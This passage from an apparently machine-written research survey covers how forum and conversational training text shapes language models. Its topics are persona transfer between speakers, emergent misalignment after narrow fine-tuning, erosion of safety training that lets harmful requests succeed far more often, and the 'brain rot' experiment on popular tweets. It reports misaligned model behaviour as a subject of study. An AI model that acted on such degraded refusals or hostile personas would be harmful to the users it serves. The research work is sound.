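In one comparison that comes close to conversational structure, both types were polite, but one gave help and the other asked for it. The assistant adopted the helper's quirk about 30% of the time and the asker's about 20%. On a real forum, an assistant might therefore pick up habits mainly from people who answer questions patiently, and hecklers might influence it less than their share of the posts suggests.

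These results fit the general idea that models transfer traits between speakers, but they complicate the persona selection model. A story about somebody else is not direct evidence of what the Assistant is like, and pretraining data are unlikely to contain a coherent character who is helpful and talks about bees when told not to do something. *Story Imprinting* proposes a looser mechanism, in which training links an internal state, such as "a helpful speaker has just been insulted", to a behaviour, and the behaviour recurs whenever the internal state is similar enough.

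When the researchers trained a model that had only been pretrained, and mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pretraining data, much less transferred. A forum that makes up a small part of a large corpus might therefore influence a model less than these experiments suggest.

### A persona present from the start of pretraining

Minder and colleagues added comments in a chosen voice to pretraining data and measured how they affected the resulting assistant. They pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. In about 10% of the documents, they inserted a comment, averaging 53 tokens, that responded to the text in the first person according to a written set of values. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for one model, only in the last stage for another, and never for a third. Every model then had the same post-training, which used replies in the same voice.

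On moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, the model trained with comments throughout chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without them, and about 19 points less often than the model trained with comments only late. Adding comments late was enough to make a model resist attempts to trick it into harmful replies. In smaller models, the advantage on the dilemmas was only about 2 and 4 points. The large gap appears at only one scale and with one random seed, so the experiment needs to be repeated.

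The team also checked whether traits from pretraining survive when post-training doesn't mention them. They removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the values document. The model with comments throughout still cited such articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without comments never did.

In a further test, third-person comments and plain summaries left the smaller models' adherence to the values close to that of a model with no comments, so extra text in the same places wasn't enough. A second test varied the post-training replies, and the improvement on the dilemmas appeared only when they matched the voice of the inserted comments. Putting the same marker token before the assistant's replies as before the comments made little difference.

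The failure of third-person comments is hard to reconcile with *Story Imprinting*, where third-person stories had a strong effect. The stories contained a lot of direct speech and were used to train finished assistants, while the comments were used to train small models from scratch, and either difference could be responsible. Ordinary forum text differs from both the stories and the comments because no one wrote it to resemble the assistant's later replies.

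### Rival explanations

A model that turns curt after training on curt posts might have learned only a surface pattern, that short lines follow short lines, and nothing about speakers. In that case the habit should fade when a prompt looks nothing like the source, and the model shouldn't pick up traits that the posts didn't display. If the persona account is right, the model should pick up related traits too, so one trained on dismissive replies about cookware might also be less patient with a grieving user. The spreadsheet experiment favours the persona account here, because the assistant later stated a preference that never appeared in the stories.

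Changing the prompt's format is a weaker test. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which emergent misalignment disappeared on general tests but remained on prompts that resembled the training context. Surface imitation would produce this pattern, but so could a persona that depends on context. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that a persona's strength in familiar domains often predicts its strength in unfamiliar ones.

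The model may instead learn the content directly. A forum full of bad advice would then teach it to give bad advice, even if it inferred nothing about the adviser. On this account, the same replies should have the same effect whoever gives them and whatever message they answer. The persona account predicts that these details matter, and they did in the security-course control and the university experiment. Content learning may still come first. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which draws on more than a million model responses, reports that models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping training early could keep the skill without the misalignment. A short training run on forum text might likewise teach a model the forum's information but few of its manners.

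The third rival explanation is the loss of earlier safety training. Giordani argues that emergent misalignment occurs mostly because fine-tuning erodes the alignment added in post-training, and older behaviour from pretraining returns. Giordani compared how probable three versions of a Qwen model made a harmful answer about wanting to kill dangerous people. The probability was similarly high in the pretrained version and the version trained on insecure code, and much lower in the original assistant. Giordani reports the same pattern across datasets, but doesn't claim that the gradient analysis proves the cause.

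Minder and colleagues saw such erosion when they trained their finished models further on chemistry teaching material. The success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in one of the earlier safety examples for every 20 chemistry examples brought it back to about 2%. Chemistry lessons have no hostile author for the model to imitate, so this is the generic drift that a neutral-text control is meant to detect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats weakened refusals and emergent misalignment as separate failures, and pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

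Erosion and the persona account predict different directions of change. If erosion were the whole explanation, training on a forum with patient users and training on one with hostile users would both move an assistant back toward its pretrained behaviour, by amounts that depend on how much training it received. The persona account predicts that the two forums will move it in different directions relative to a control trained on neutral text. It also predicts an effect in a model that has only been pretrained, which has no safety training to lose. *Story Imprinting* found such an effect in a pretrained model, where helpful and dismissive personas each tended to adopt the quirks of the characters they resembled.

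## A controlled experiment on popular and short posts

A post taken out of its thread keeps two of the five parts of conversational structure, its brevity and its audience's response. Xing and colleagues studied these two in their Twitter experiment. The experiment can show whether popular tweets change a model differently from tweets that got little response, but not whether a model learns to converse as Twitter users do, because the tweets came without the messages around them.

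"Brain rot" is a popular name for the mental decline said to come from mindlessly scrolling through trivial content. The team hypothesized that a language model declines in a similar way when developers keep training it on engaging but undemanding text.

### The design

The team used four models already trained as assistants, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Qwen 3 4B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. The team continued pretraining each model on 1.22 million tokens of tweets, repeated three times. Raw tweets damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so the team then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with model-written answers. The team fine-tuned the reference models on the same 5,000 examples without first training them on the tweets.

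Xing and colleagues defined junk in two ways. The engagement definition counted a tweet as junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. Control tweets had more than 100 tokens and at most 500 of these interactions. For the quality definition, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classified tweets by their content. It labeled conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasts about a perfect life as junk, and accurate or thoughtful tweets as controls. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

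The code that Xing and colleagues published trains the model only on the text of each tweet, not on its like count. Any effect of popularity must therefore come from differences in the wording or content of popular tweets.

The tests covered four areas. ARC-Challenge contains the harder questions from a set of multiple-choice school science problems, and the main results come from a version that asks the model to think step by step. RULER has 13 tasks that involve finding and combining items in a long text. AdvBench contains harmful instructions, and GPT-4o rated the risk in the models' replies to them. TRAIT is a personality test.

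### The dose-response results

To see whether more junk did more damage, the team trained Llama 3 8B on five mixtures of junk and control tweets with the same total number of tokens. These are the results under the engagement definition:

| Share of junk tweets | Science questions with reasoning | Long-text tasks | Harmful-request risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
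| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |

Accuracy on the science questions falls with each increase in the share of junk, by 14.9 points in all. Nearly half of that loss comes between 80% and 100% junk, and the first 20% lowers accuracy by less than a point. A small share of junk tweets therefore did little harm to reasoning in this setting.

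The paper also reports a second set of scores for the control and the mixtures, which gives a rough idea of the noise. On the science questions, the two sets never differ by more than about 3 points, and both show the decline. The drop from 74.9 to 57.2 quoted in the abstract comes from the second set. The other measures vary more between the sets. With 20% junk, the harmful-request risk is 68.6 in one set and 91.6 in the other, and with 50% junk, the psychopathy score is 29.4 in one and 57.2 in the other. Differences of 10 or 20 points on these two measures are therefore unreliable without repeated runs.

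Junk tweets selected for low-quality content did less damage than those selected for popularity and brevity regardless of content. Llama 3 8B scored 67.7 on the science questions after training on this junk alone, compared with 76.6 after training on high-quality tweets. Replacing a fifth of the junk with high-quality tweets raised the score to 77.6.

All four models did worse on the science questions and the long-text tasks after training on the popular, short tweets than after training on the control tweets, but Llama 3 8B's drop on the science questions was extreme. The Qwen models lost between 3.9 and 6.7 points on those questions. On the long-text tasks, the smallest Qwen model lost 20.2 points and Qwen 3 4B lost only 0.8. The published code lists Qwen 3 4B as a "Thinking" version, which its developers trained to write out long reasoning. That training may have protected it.

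### How much of the damage is generic drift

The control tweets were chosen from the opposite end of the scale, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show what effect ordinary text would have had. The latest version of the paper adds two more controls for Llama 3 8B, the C4 web corpus and a random sample of tweets, with the same number of tokens and the same instruction tuning.

| Training text | Science questions with reasoning | Long-text tasks | Harmful-request risk |
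|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, less popular tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Web text (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on the short, popular tweets lowered the model's score on the science questions by 20.0 points, and training on C4, a dataset of ordinary web text, lowered it by 10.6. About half of the loss therefore also occurs with ordinary web text, as does about half of the rise in harmful-request risk. On the long-text tasks, C4 lowered the score by only 3.6 points, compared with 22.9 for the tweets.

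Training on random tweets separates the effect of Twitter in general from the effect of popular, short tweets. On the science questions, random tweets did no more harm than C4, and short, popular tweets lowered the score by a further 9.6 points. On the long-text tasks, random tweets alone produced about three-quarters of the damage. About half of all tweets in the collection have 30 tokens or fewer, but fewer than 3% have more than 500 reactions, so a random sample contains many short tweets and few popular ones. This suggests that training on short text makes a model worse at working with long documents, and that something about popular tweets harms its reasoning.

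The training recipe itself was fairly harsh. In this experiment, 1.22 million tokens of ordinary web text lowered the score on a reasoning test by more than 10 points, whereas *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) finds that continual pretraining on a specialised domain usually causes low to moderate forgetting. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, made a large difference. When the team raised it tenfold, the long-text score fell to 40.3 even with the control tweets, and to 11.6 with the junk. When they lowered it tenfold, the scores were 91.9 and 87.6.

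The gap between junk and control on the long-text tasks shrank from 18.7 points at the normal learning rate to 4.3 at the lowest. On the science questions without written reasoning, it hardly changed, from 4.6 to 4.1 points. The model also learned the tweets less well at the lowest rate, which may be the only reason the long-text gap shrank. Repeating the tweets doesn't explain the gap, since the gap on the long-text tasks was already 19.4 points after one pass.

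*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift in how a model handles the kind of text it was pretrained on, and concludes that learning new data doesn't have to cause it. Most of its experiments used models with 46 million weights or fewer, far smaller than Llama 3 8B. If the conclusion holds for larger models, much of the damage from training on C4 and on tweets is avoidable.

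Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the harder science questions, answered without written reasoning, fell from 57.8 to 52.7 after training on the junk tweets, about as far as the 8B model's fell from its own starting point. But the team reports no 70B model trained on the control data, so the drop could be mostly generic drift.

### Popularity and length tested separately

Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on tweets selected by one criterion at a time. For length, they compared tweets of fewer than 30 tokens with tweets of more than 100, regardless of popularity. For popularity, they compared tweets with more than 500 reactions with tweets that had none, regardless of length.

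Popular tweets reduced accuracy on the science questions by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for short tweets. On the long-text tasks, the drop was slightly larger for short tweets, at 16.9 points compared with 13.7. Short tweets also had a larger effect on responses to harmful requests, raising the risk score from 61.2 to 89.8, while popular tweets raised it from 64.8 to 71.2.

The result for reasoning is more reliable than the result for harmful requests. It agrees with the comparison with random tweets, and the model trained on popular tweets of any length scored 54.1, slightly below the 57.3 for tweets both popular and short. The result for harmful requests is doubtful because that measure differed by up to 23 points between the paper's two sets of scores. In the same comparison, tweets both short and popular raised the risk by only 11.2 points over their own control, less than short tweets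 alone did.

The size of each effect also depends on the thresholds. The step from 0 to 500 reactions isn't necessarily equivalent to the step from 100 tokens to 30, so the experiment can't establish that popularity matters more than length in general. It does show that the two have different effects.

Another problem with the length test is that the short tweets may have led to more weight updates than the long ones, even though both sets contained the same amount of text. In the example training file that Xing and colleagues published, each tweet is a separate training example, and the model updates its weights after every eight. It takes more than 40,000 tweets of under 30 tokens each to reach 1.22 million tokens, but fewer than 12,200 tweets of over 100 tokens each. Over three passes, the short tweets would produce more than 15,000 updates and the long ones fewer than 4,600. However,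 the example file's learning rate is ten times the one in the paper, so the actual runs may have used other settings. Unequal numbers of updates should be much less of a problem for the popularity test, because popularity and length were only weakly correlated.

### Answering without reasoning

Thought-skipping, as Xing and colleagues call it, is the change that comes closest to a disposition. They had GPT-4o-mini label the errors in the wrong answers to the science questions. Three of its labels count as thought-skipping: no reasoning, reasoning without a plan, and a plan with some steps skipped. The other labels were faulty logic and factual errors.

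Training on tweets that were popular as well as short changed the kinds of errors Llama 3 8B made much more than the number of errors. After training on short tweets alone, the model got 402 of 1,172 questions wrong, and 29.8% of those wrong answers (about 120) contained no reasoning. After training on short and popular tweets, it got 501 wrong, and 74.8% of those answers (about 375) contained no reasoning. Wrong answers without a plan fell from about 144 to 53, and those with factual errors fell from about 134 to 59.

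These figures suggest that the brevity of the tweets only partly explains why the model stops giving its reasoning. Both sets consisted of short tweets, yet the model was far more likely to omit its reasoning after training on the popular ones. Popular tweets may more often be punchlines or verdicts given without reasons, like the reply on the anonymous board in the opening example, but nobody has yet checked the tweets for this.

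The scores also suggest that the junk-trained model lost reasoning ability rather than knowledge. Without written reasoning, it scored 41.6 on the science questions and the control-trained model scored 46.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the junk-trained model's score by 15.6 points and the control-trained model's by 25.9, which widened the gap from 4.6 points to 14.9.

The team labelled only wrong answers, so the figures don't show how often the models skipped reasoning and were still right. In the paper's main analysis, more than 70% of wrong answers lacked reasoning in every condition, including the control, so the rise to 84% after training on popular, short tweets was modest. Labelling every answer from every model would show how large the change was.

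### The personality scores

The paper's most striking claim is that popular, short tweets give a model "dark" traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The evidence comes from TRAIT, whose developers expanded standard questionnaire items into thousands of everyday situations, according to *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026). The psychopathy scores of the four models were as follows:

| Model | No tweets | After control tweets | After short, popular tweets |
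|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Only Llama 3 8B showed a large increase, and half of it came from the control tweets. Its score fell from 39.3 to 29.4 as the share of junk rose from 20% to 50%, then jumped to 74.1 at 80%. In Qwen 3 4B, both kinds of tweets lowered the score almost to zero. These results would be hard to explain if popular tweets taught models a psychopathic character.

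Weakened safety training is a more likely cause of part of the rise. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), which introduced TRAIT, found that models with safety training were unusually resistant to prompts for highly psychopathic answers. It conjectures that psychopathy is the dark trait closest to the harms safety training targets. If so, training that weakens refusals could raise the psychopathy score without giving the model a new character. This would explain the effect of the control tweets, but not the further 36 points after junk, unless junk also eroded safety training faster. Personality scores for C4 or random tweets could have helped separate the explanations, but Xing and colleagues don't report them.

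Agreeableness changed less but more consistently. It was lower after training on junk tweets than on control tweets in all four models, by 11.0 points in Llama 3 8B and by 2.3 to 2.7 points in the others. Narcissism was higher in three of the four. Small shifts in the same direction across models are better evidence of a learned tendency than one large score, though each figure seems to come from a single trained model. The scores also don't show that the models became less pleasant in conversation.

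### Other differences between the tweets

The junk tweets differed from the control tweets in more than length and popularity. Xing and colleagues ran automatic classifiers on 5,000 tweets from each set and measured the differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread within the groups. The junk tweets, which were short and popular, were more negative (0.55), used "I" and "me" more (0.33) and were angrier (0.24). They also contained slightly more insults and toxic language. The researchers regard these differences as possible causes of the personality changes but don't claim to have shown this.

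Negativity alone can't explain the loss of reasoning. Under the quality definition, the junk tweets were less negative than the control tweets, which included long political commentary, but Llama 3 8B still lost 8.9 points on the science questions. The junk tweets were angrier and more self-referring under both definitions, so those differences could still explain the loss. Length could too, because GPT-4o-mini tended to judge shorter tweets as lower in quality.

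Repetition is a less likely cause. Exact duplicates made up 14.1% of the control tweets but 5.1% of the junk, and vocabulary was about equally varied in both.

The control tweets may also have been unusual. Only 1.3% of tweets in the collection have more than 100 tokens. Even under Twitter's later limit of 280 characters, a tweet that long has fewer than three characters per token, while ordinary English has about four. Many of the control tweets therefore probably consist largely of links, usernames and hashtags, which tokenizers split into small pieces. This would also help explain the duplicates and the lack of self-reference. Random tweets are a better comparison for measuring how selecting popular posts affects a model.

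The team didn't sort the engagement-based sets by topic and says its analysis can't isolate the effect of particular content such as misinformation. A joke about a celebrity and an argument about tax may attract very different numbers of likes, so part of the 16.6-point effect of popularity could be due to subject matter.

### Attempts to repair the damage

Xing and colleagues tried to undo the damage in the Llama 3 8B model that they had trained on junk alone. They first gave the model a critique listing its reasoning failures and asked it to answer again. When the model wrote its own critiques, it skipped reasoning less often but made even more errors. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, the rate of skipping returned to about its original level after six rounds. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out errors of fact and logic, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had kept its own ability to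 reason.

Further training repaired only part of the damage. The team increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 Alpaca examples, which contain 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Training on up to 1.2 million tokens of control tweets helped less than the instruction tuning. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the original model on the science questions, 9 points below it on the long-text tasks and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the model had deeply internalised the damage.

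That conclusion may be too strong, because Alpaca may be a poor tool for this repair. *InstructReplay* (2026) studied how to preserve a model's general behaviour while teaching it new facts. Mixing in the original model's own answers lowered its score on a mathematics test by only 0.2 points. Mixing in a dataset's answers lowered it by 4.3 points, because fitting answers in a different style changed the model's behaviour in other ways, even though its replies stayed as long as before. Alpaca's answers also came from a different model, so some of the remaining gap could be a side effect of the repair. Giving a control-trained model the same 50,000 examples would show how much.

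The order of training may matter too. Before any instruction tuning, the junk-trained model scored 29.6 on the long-text tasks and the control-trained model scored 80.7. After tuning, they scored 71.8 and 90.9. So much of the apparent loss was a failure to follow instructions, which tuning on 5,000 examples largely repaired. On the science questions without written reasoning, the same tuning widened the gap from 5.2 to 7.1 points, so the damage there seems to be different.

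### What a matched experiment would need

A better test of popularity would pair each popular tweet with an ignored one that has the same topic and length and similar scores for sentiment, anger and self-reference. The collection contains about 15 tweets with no reactions for every tweet with more than 500, so there should be enough ignored tweets to find matches. Matching on the author's number of followers would also help, because a dull tweet from a famous account can become popular. Training on an unmatched pair of datasets as well would show the combined effect of popularity and these other factors.

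The same approach would not work well for length because long tweets are too rare. Researchers could instead rewrite the same content in a short and a long version, much as Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote replies in a warmer tone. They would also need to pack the texts into blocks of equal length so that every model receives the same number of updates.

Replay mixes text like the model's earlier training data into the new text, which would reduce generic drift in every condition. *Replay on Demand* (2026) reports that replay substantially reduces forgetting compared with continual pretraining alone. If popular tweets still weakened reasoning when both conditions used replay, forgetting would be a much less likely explanation.

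*Social Priors* (2026) is a useful guide to choosing doses. It replaced 0, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100% of a fixed amount of web text with documents that portray people as antisocial, and trained three models with different random seeds at each dose. At 1%, the models endorsed that picture of people 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% for models trained on web text alone. Two versions of the documents changed the models' stated beliefs by the same amount at that dose, but in a behavioural test, models trained on one version sent an average of $4.38 and models trained on the other sent $5.41. An experiment on popular tweets should therefore measure what models do in free-form replies as well as their questionnaire answers.

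No independent team appears to have replicated the Twitter experiment. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) reuses the tweets with two other model families, Pythia and OLMo, but to test a method for telling high-quality data from junk. Xing and colleagues have released their code and the trained versions of all four models at every dose, which would make a replication easier. Other researchers could already check the released models' correct answers for missing reasoning, but measuring how much the results vary by chance would require new training runs.

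## Experiments that change layout, turns or speaker roles

The Twitter experiment used posts without their threads. To learn how threads affect a model, an experimenter has to keep the material the same and change how one message follows another, who seems to be speaking, or whose words the model learns to predict. Several teams have come close to doing this, but most wanted higher benchmark scores and measured little else, so there is much more evidence about accuracy than about dispositions such as asking questions.

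### One thread in three layouts

Suppose someone on the cookery forum asks whether a cast-iron pan can soak overnight. Ana replies that it will rust by morning. Ben asks Ana whether that applies even to a well-seasoned pan. Cleo answers the original question and recommends wiping the pan with oil. A training document is a single string of text, so a developer has to flatten this small tree somehow. Soldaini and colleagues compared three ways of doing so with Reddit threads. Applied to the cookery thread, they look like this:

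| Layout | Documents | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Single comments | 4 | The question, Ana's reply, Ben's reply and Cleo's reply, each on its own |
| Partial threads | 3 | The question on its own; Ana's reply followed by Ben's; Cleo's reply on its own |
| Whole thread | 1 | The question, then Ana's reply indented once, Ben's indented twice and Cleo's indented once |

With single comments, the training text includes Ben's doubt without the claim he is doubting. Partial threads put Ben's reply back after Ana's, but they still separate Ana's reply from the question and cut off long reply chains at a fixed depth. Only the whole thread preserves every reply link, using indentation to mark them, much like code.

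For each layout, the team trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens. The single-comment layout gave the best benchmark results. The team didn't quantify the advantage but published training curves, mainly for HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the sensible ending to a short passage.

Soldaini and colleagues suggest that the artificial formatting needed to join comments may interfere with learning. In an appendix, they add that this formatting might introduce undesirable text, such as short and repeated comments. They tested neither idea. If the formatting itself is the cause, a cleaner way of marking replies could remove the disadvantage. If short comments are the cause, then the three layouts differed in content as well as arrangement, and the experiment tests structure less directly than it appears to.

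None of the eight benchmarks contains a conversation, so the result also doesn't show how layout affects a model's conversational manners. A model that had learned from whole threads to answer the previous speaker would not score higher for it. Someone could train two models on the same comments, each with a different layout, then count how often each model agrees, objects or asks a question in free-form replies.

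Soldaini and colleagues used single Reddit comments in their corpus. They also set a minimum vote score, partly because low scores are more common deep inside a thread, so this filter removes even more of the conversation. Because they also required at least 500 characters, the Reddit portion consists mostly of self-contained paragraphs that were written as replies.

According to Soldaini and colleagues, the developers of OPT, a 2022 model, kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread. This removed 66% of the data but left real back-and-forth. LLaMA's developers took 2% of their training mixture from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. HPLT v2, an open corpus from 2025, gets its forum text from crawled web pages, which probably keep posts in the order the page displayed them. It contains about 314 billion tokens of discussion, enough to train a model on discussion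 alone.

### Forum discussion as a register

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) trained one model per register on text from the HPLT v2 dataset. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as instructions, news or interactive discussion. An automatic classifier had labelled the texts by register. Each model had 1.71 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The scores below are average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

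| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole corpus | 45.7 |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2 |
| Opinion | 44.7 |
| Narrative | 44.1 |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1 |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2 |
| News | 41.8 |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8 |

Discussion forums did better than news articles, which developers tend to regard as high-quality text, but worse than opinion, a category that includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons. The team also tried mixtures with equal shares of each register. Instructions, descriptions and pages that combine instruction with information together scored 46.6. Adding opinion raised the score to 47.5, adding both opinion and narrative gave 47.2, and adding discussion as well lowered it to 46.4.

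Adding forum text may have lowered the score because the model learned something unhelpful from it, or only because it reduced the share of every other register from a fifth to a sixth. Myntti and colleagues leave both explanations open. They trained one model per mixture, so a difference of less than a point could also be partly due to chance.

Comparing opinion with discussion doesn't isolate the effect of people answering each other, even though both registers are full of personal views, because the team didn't hold topic constant. They sampled pages by register and took whatever subjects came with them, and the benchmark results show the effect. The model trained on instructions did unusually well on questions about handling physical objects. The news model was weak overall but better on MMLU, which the researchers attribute to articles on politics, business and science. Wettig and colleagues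 found that most subjects turn up in most formats, but the proportions still differ. Controlling for topic would require sampling every register with the same mix of subjects.

A result that seems to be about register can come from a single source in the training text, even when the amount of text is fixed. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) continued the pretraining of nine models on Québec French, using 30 million tokens each time. The formal text came from literature, Wikipedia and a newspaper. Nearly 80% of the informal text came from web forums, and the rest from social media, video comments and transcribed speech. In one test, a model chooses the meaning of a regional expression from ten options.

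Training on informal text alone made eight of the nine models worse at this, and the models scored 5.3 points higher on average after formal text than after informal text. The model that benefited most from the training scored 27.5 beforehand. Its score after training fell steadily as the share of informal text rose, from 35.7 with no informal text to 28.2 with only informal text.

Khan and colleagues then removed one genre at a time from the full mixture while keeping the number of tokens the same. Without literature, the score on the expressions test dropped from 33.7 to 28.3. Without Wikipedia, which is just as formal and supplied twice as much text, it was almost unchanged at 33.8. The benefit came from literature rather than from formal writing in general, perhaps because the older vocabulary of literary works includes the expressions in the test. Without the forums and social media,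 the score rose slightly to 34.9.

The pattern was different on a yes-or-no reading test, where the same model's score fell from 56.2 to 37.7 after further training on formal text and to 38.9 after further training on informal text. The two drops were nearly equal, so they probably came from the further training itself rather than the register. All of these tests measured comprehension, not whether the forum-trained models had begun to write like forum users.

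### Rewriting one source as conversation

Topic is easier to control if the researchers start from a single text and turn it into dialogue. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *MIND*, did this with OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They gave passages of about 500 tokens to Llama 3 70B, a much larger model than the one they planned to train, and had it rewrite each passage as a conversation. They used seven types of conversation:

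- two students
- a teacher and a student
- two professors
- a debate
- joint problem solving
- a layperson and someone who knows everything
- an interview

They then took a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 700 billion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more. About two-thirds of the new text was mathematics, and the rest was ordinary web text. Only the form of the mathematics changed between runs. One baseline used the original pages, and another used paraphrases by the same Llama model.

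On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained on the original pages scored 13.0% and the one trained on paraphrases scored 11.7%. The models trained on the seven conversational versions scored between 17.7% and 25.8%. All seven also beat both baselines on harder mathematics, MMLU and general reasoning, though by smaller amounts. The paraphrase result shows that having a stronger model rewrite the pages wasn't enough to produce these gains.

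Speaker roles seem to have mattered too, since the best type of conversation raised GSM8K scores by 8 points more than the worst, though both started from the same pages. Akter and colleagues conclude that a gap in knowledge between the speakers is essential. A speaker has to spell out each step to someone who doesn't understand, while two professors can leave out whatever they both know.

This finding may be due more to added explanation than to the conversational format. Akter and colleagues wanted the dialogues to add reasoning that the original page left out, so the content changed along with the form. The largest gains came from a dataset made of the longest of the seven conversations for each passage. They credit this to the variety of perspectives, but a simpler possibility is that longer conversations explain more. One test would be to have the same Llama model write monologues that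 spell out every step, at the same length as the conversations. If training on the monologues improved accuracy as much, the exchange between speakers would have added nothing to accuracy.

Repetition also complicates the comparison. The subset of original pages had about 4 billion tokens and training used 33 billion tokens of mathematics, so the model must have gone through those pages about eight times. The seven sets of conversations totalled 43 billion tokens, so a single type averaged about 6 billion and needed only five or six passes. Myntti and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes did little harm, and both figures are above that. Repetition can't explain everything, though. Akter and colleagues also trained a model on the full 14.7 billion tokens of original pages, which took just over two passes, and the model trained on all the conversations from the smaller subset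 still beat it by an average of 2.9 points across the two mathematics tests.

Lee, Bonab and colleagues (2025), in *DocTalk*, changed the content much less. They made 730,707 long conversations from Wikipedia in three steps:

1. Start from one article and follow its links to collect up to three related articles.
2. Cut the articles into paragraphs and put these in a new order. A scoring model, trained on real and synthetic dialogues, estimates how naturally one paragraph could follow another in conversation.
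3. Have a language model write a question before each paragraph, so that the paragraph becomes the answer.

The assistant's half of every conversation is unaltered Wikipedia text. The average conversation has 82 question-and-answer pairs and moves between articles 23 times. The researchers continued pretraining a Mistral model with 7 billion weights on a mixture that was one-quarter conversations. For comparison, they trained other copies with that quarter replaced by ordinary Wikipedia text or by versions that skipped some of the steps. They then tuned the models for chat and tested them on CoQA, which contains series of questions about a passage that depend on earlier answers.

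CoQA compares the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that match, recall is the share of the reference's words that the model produced, and F1 combines them.

| Wikipedia text in training | F1 | Precision | Recall | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary articles | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 12.6 |
| Related articles, original order | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 14.0 |
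| Related articles, original order, questions added | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 12.1 |
| Paragraphs reordered, questions added | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 9.5 |
| The same, first 30 turns only | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 9.1 |

Adding questions to articles without reordering their paragraphs led to lower scores than ordinary Wikipedia. Scores improved only when the paragraphs were also reordered, so that the conversation left one article and came back to it later. A model predicting such text has to look further back to work out what "the hospital" or "it" refers to. Lee and colleagues didn't train a model on reordered paragraphs without questions, so the reordering might have worked just as well without any conversation.

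The higher F1 score is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Recall was the same as with ordinary articles, so the whole gain came from precision, and the answers were about a quarter shorter. Dropping a quarter of the words while keeping all the matching ones would raise precision from 0.31 to about 0.41, a larger rise than the one measured. Training on dialogue may have taught the model to answer more briefly, which would be a small change in disposition that showed up as accuracy on the benchmark.

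A second test suggests that understanding improved somewhat. Lee and colleagues wrote 73 shopping conversations in which the reply had to address things the customer had mentioned earlier. By the strictest measure, the model trained on the reordered conversations covered 33% of these things, compared with 25% for the model trained on ordinary articles. Shorter answers would not raise this score. But the test set is small, and the model trained on only the first 30 turns, which had the best CoQA score, covered only 19%.

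### Cutting conversations to fewer turns

Researchers can change the number of turns in a chat log without rewriting anything. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 7B on conversations with up to eight user turns, and on the same conversations cut to four, two or one.

They first needed to measure conversational ability separately from general ability. Their benchmark puts a self-contained request at the end of a conversation on a related subject. The model answers the request there and again without the conversation, and GPT-4.1 judges which answer is better. If the earlier turns make no difference, the answer from the conversation should win about 50% of the time. Most of the ten chat models they tested scored lower, including GPT-5 Chat at 40.2%.

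The team used the 10,000 added conversations for fine-tuning and, separately, for preference tuning, which teaches the model to favour the better of two replies. In the table, "own answers" marks the comparison with the model's own answers to the request alone, and "GPT-4" marks the comparison with GPT-4's answers to the request.

| Most user turns per added conversation | Fine-tuned: own answers (%) | Fine-tuned: GPT-4 (%) | Fine-tuned: MMLU (%) | Preference-tuned: own answers (%) |
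|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added data | 30.1 | 10.0 | 66.7 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 40.2 | 16.9 | 59.7 | 38.9 |
| 2 | 43.5 | 20.7 | 62.2 | 41.6 |
| 4 | 41.8 | 21.3 | 63.1 | 42.9 |
| 8 | 41.9 | 20.7 | 63.2 | 40.9 |

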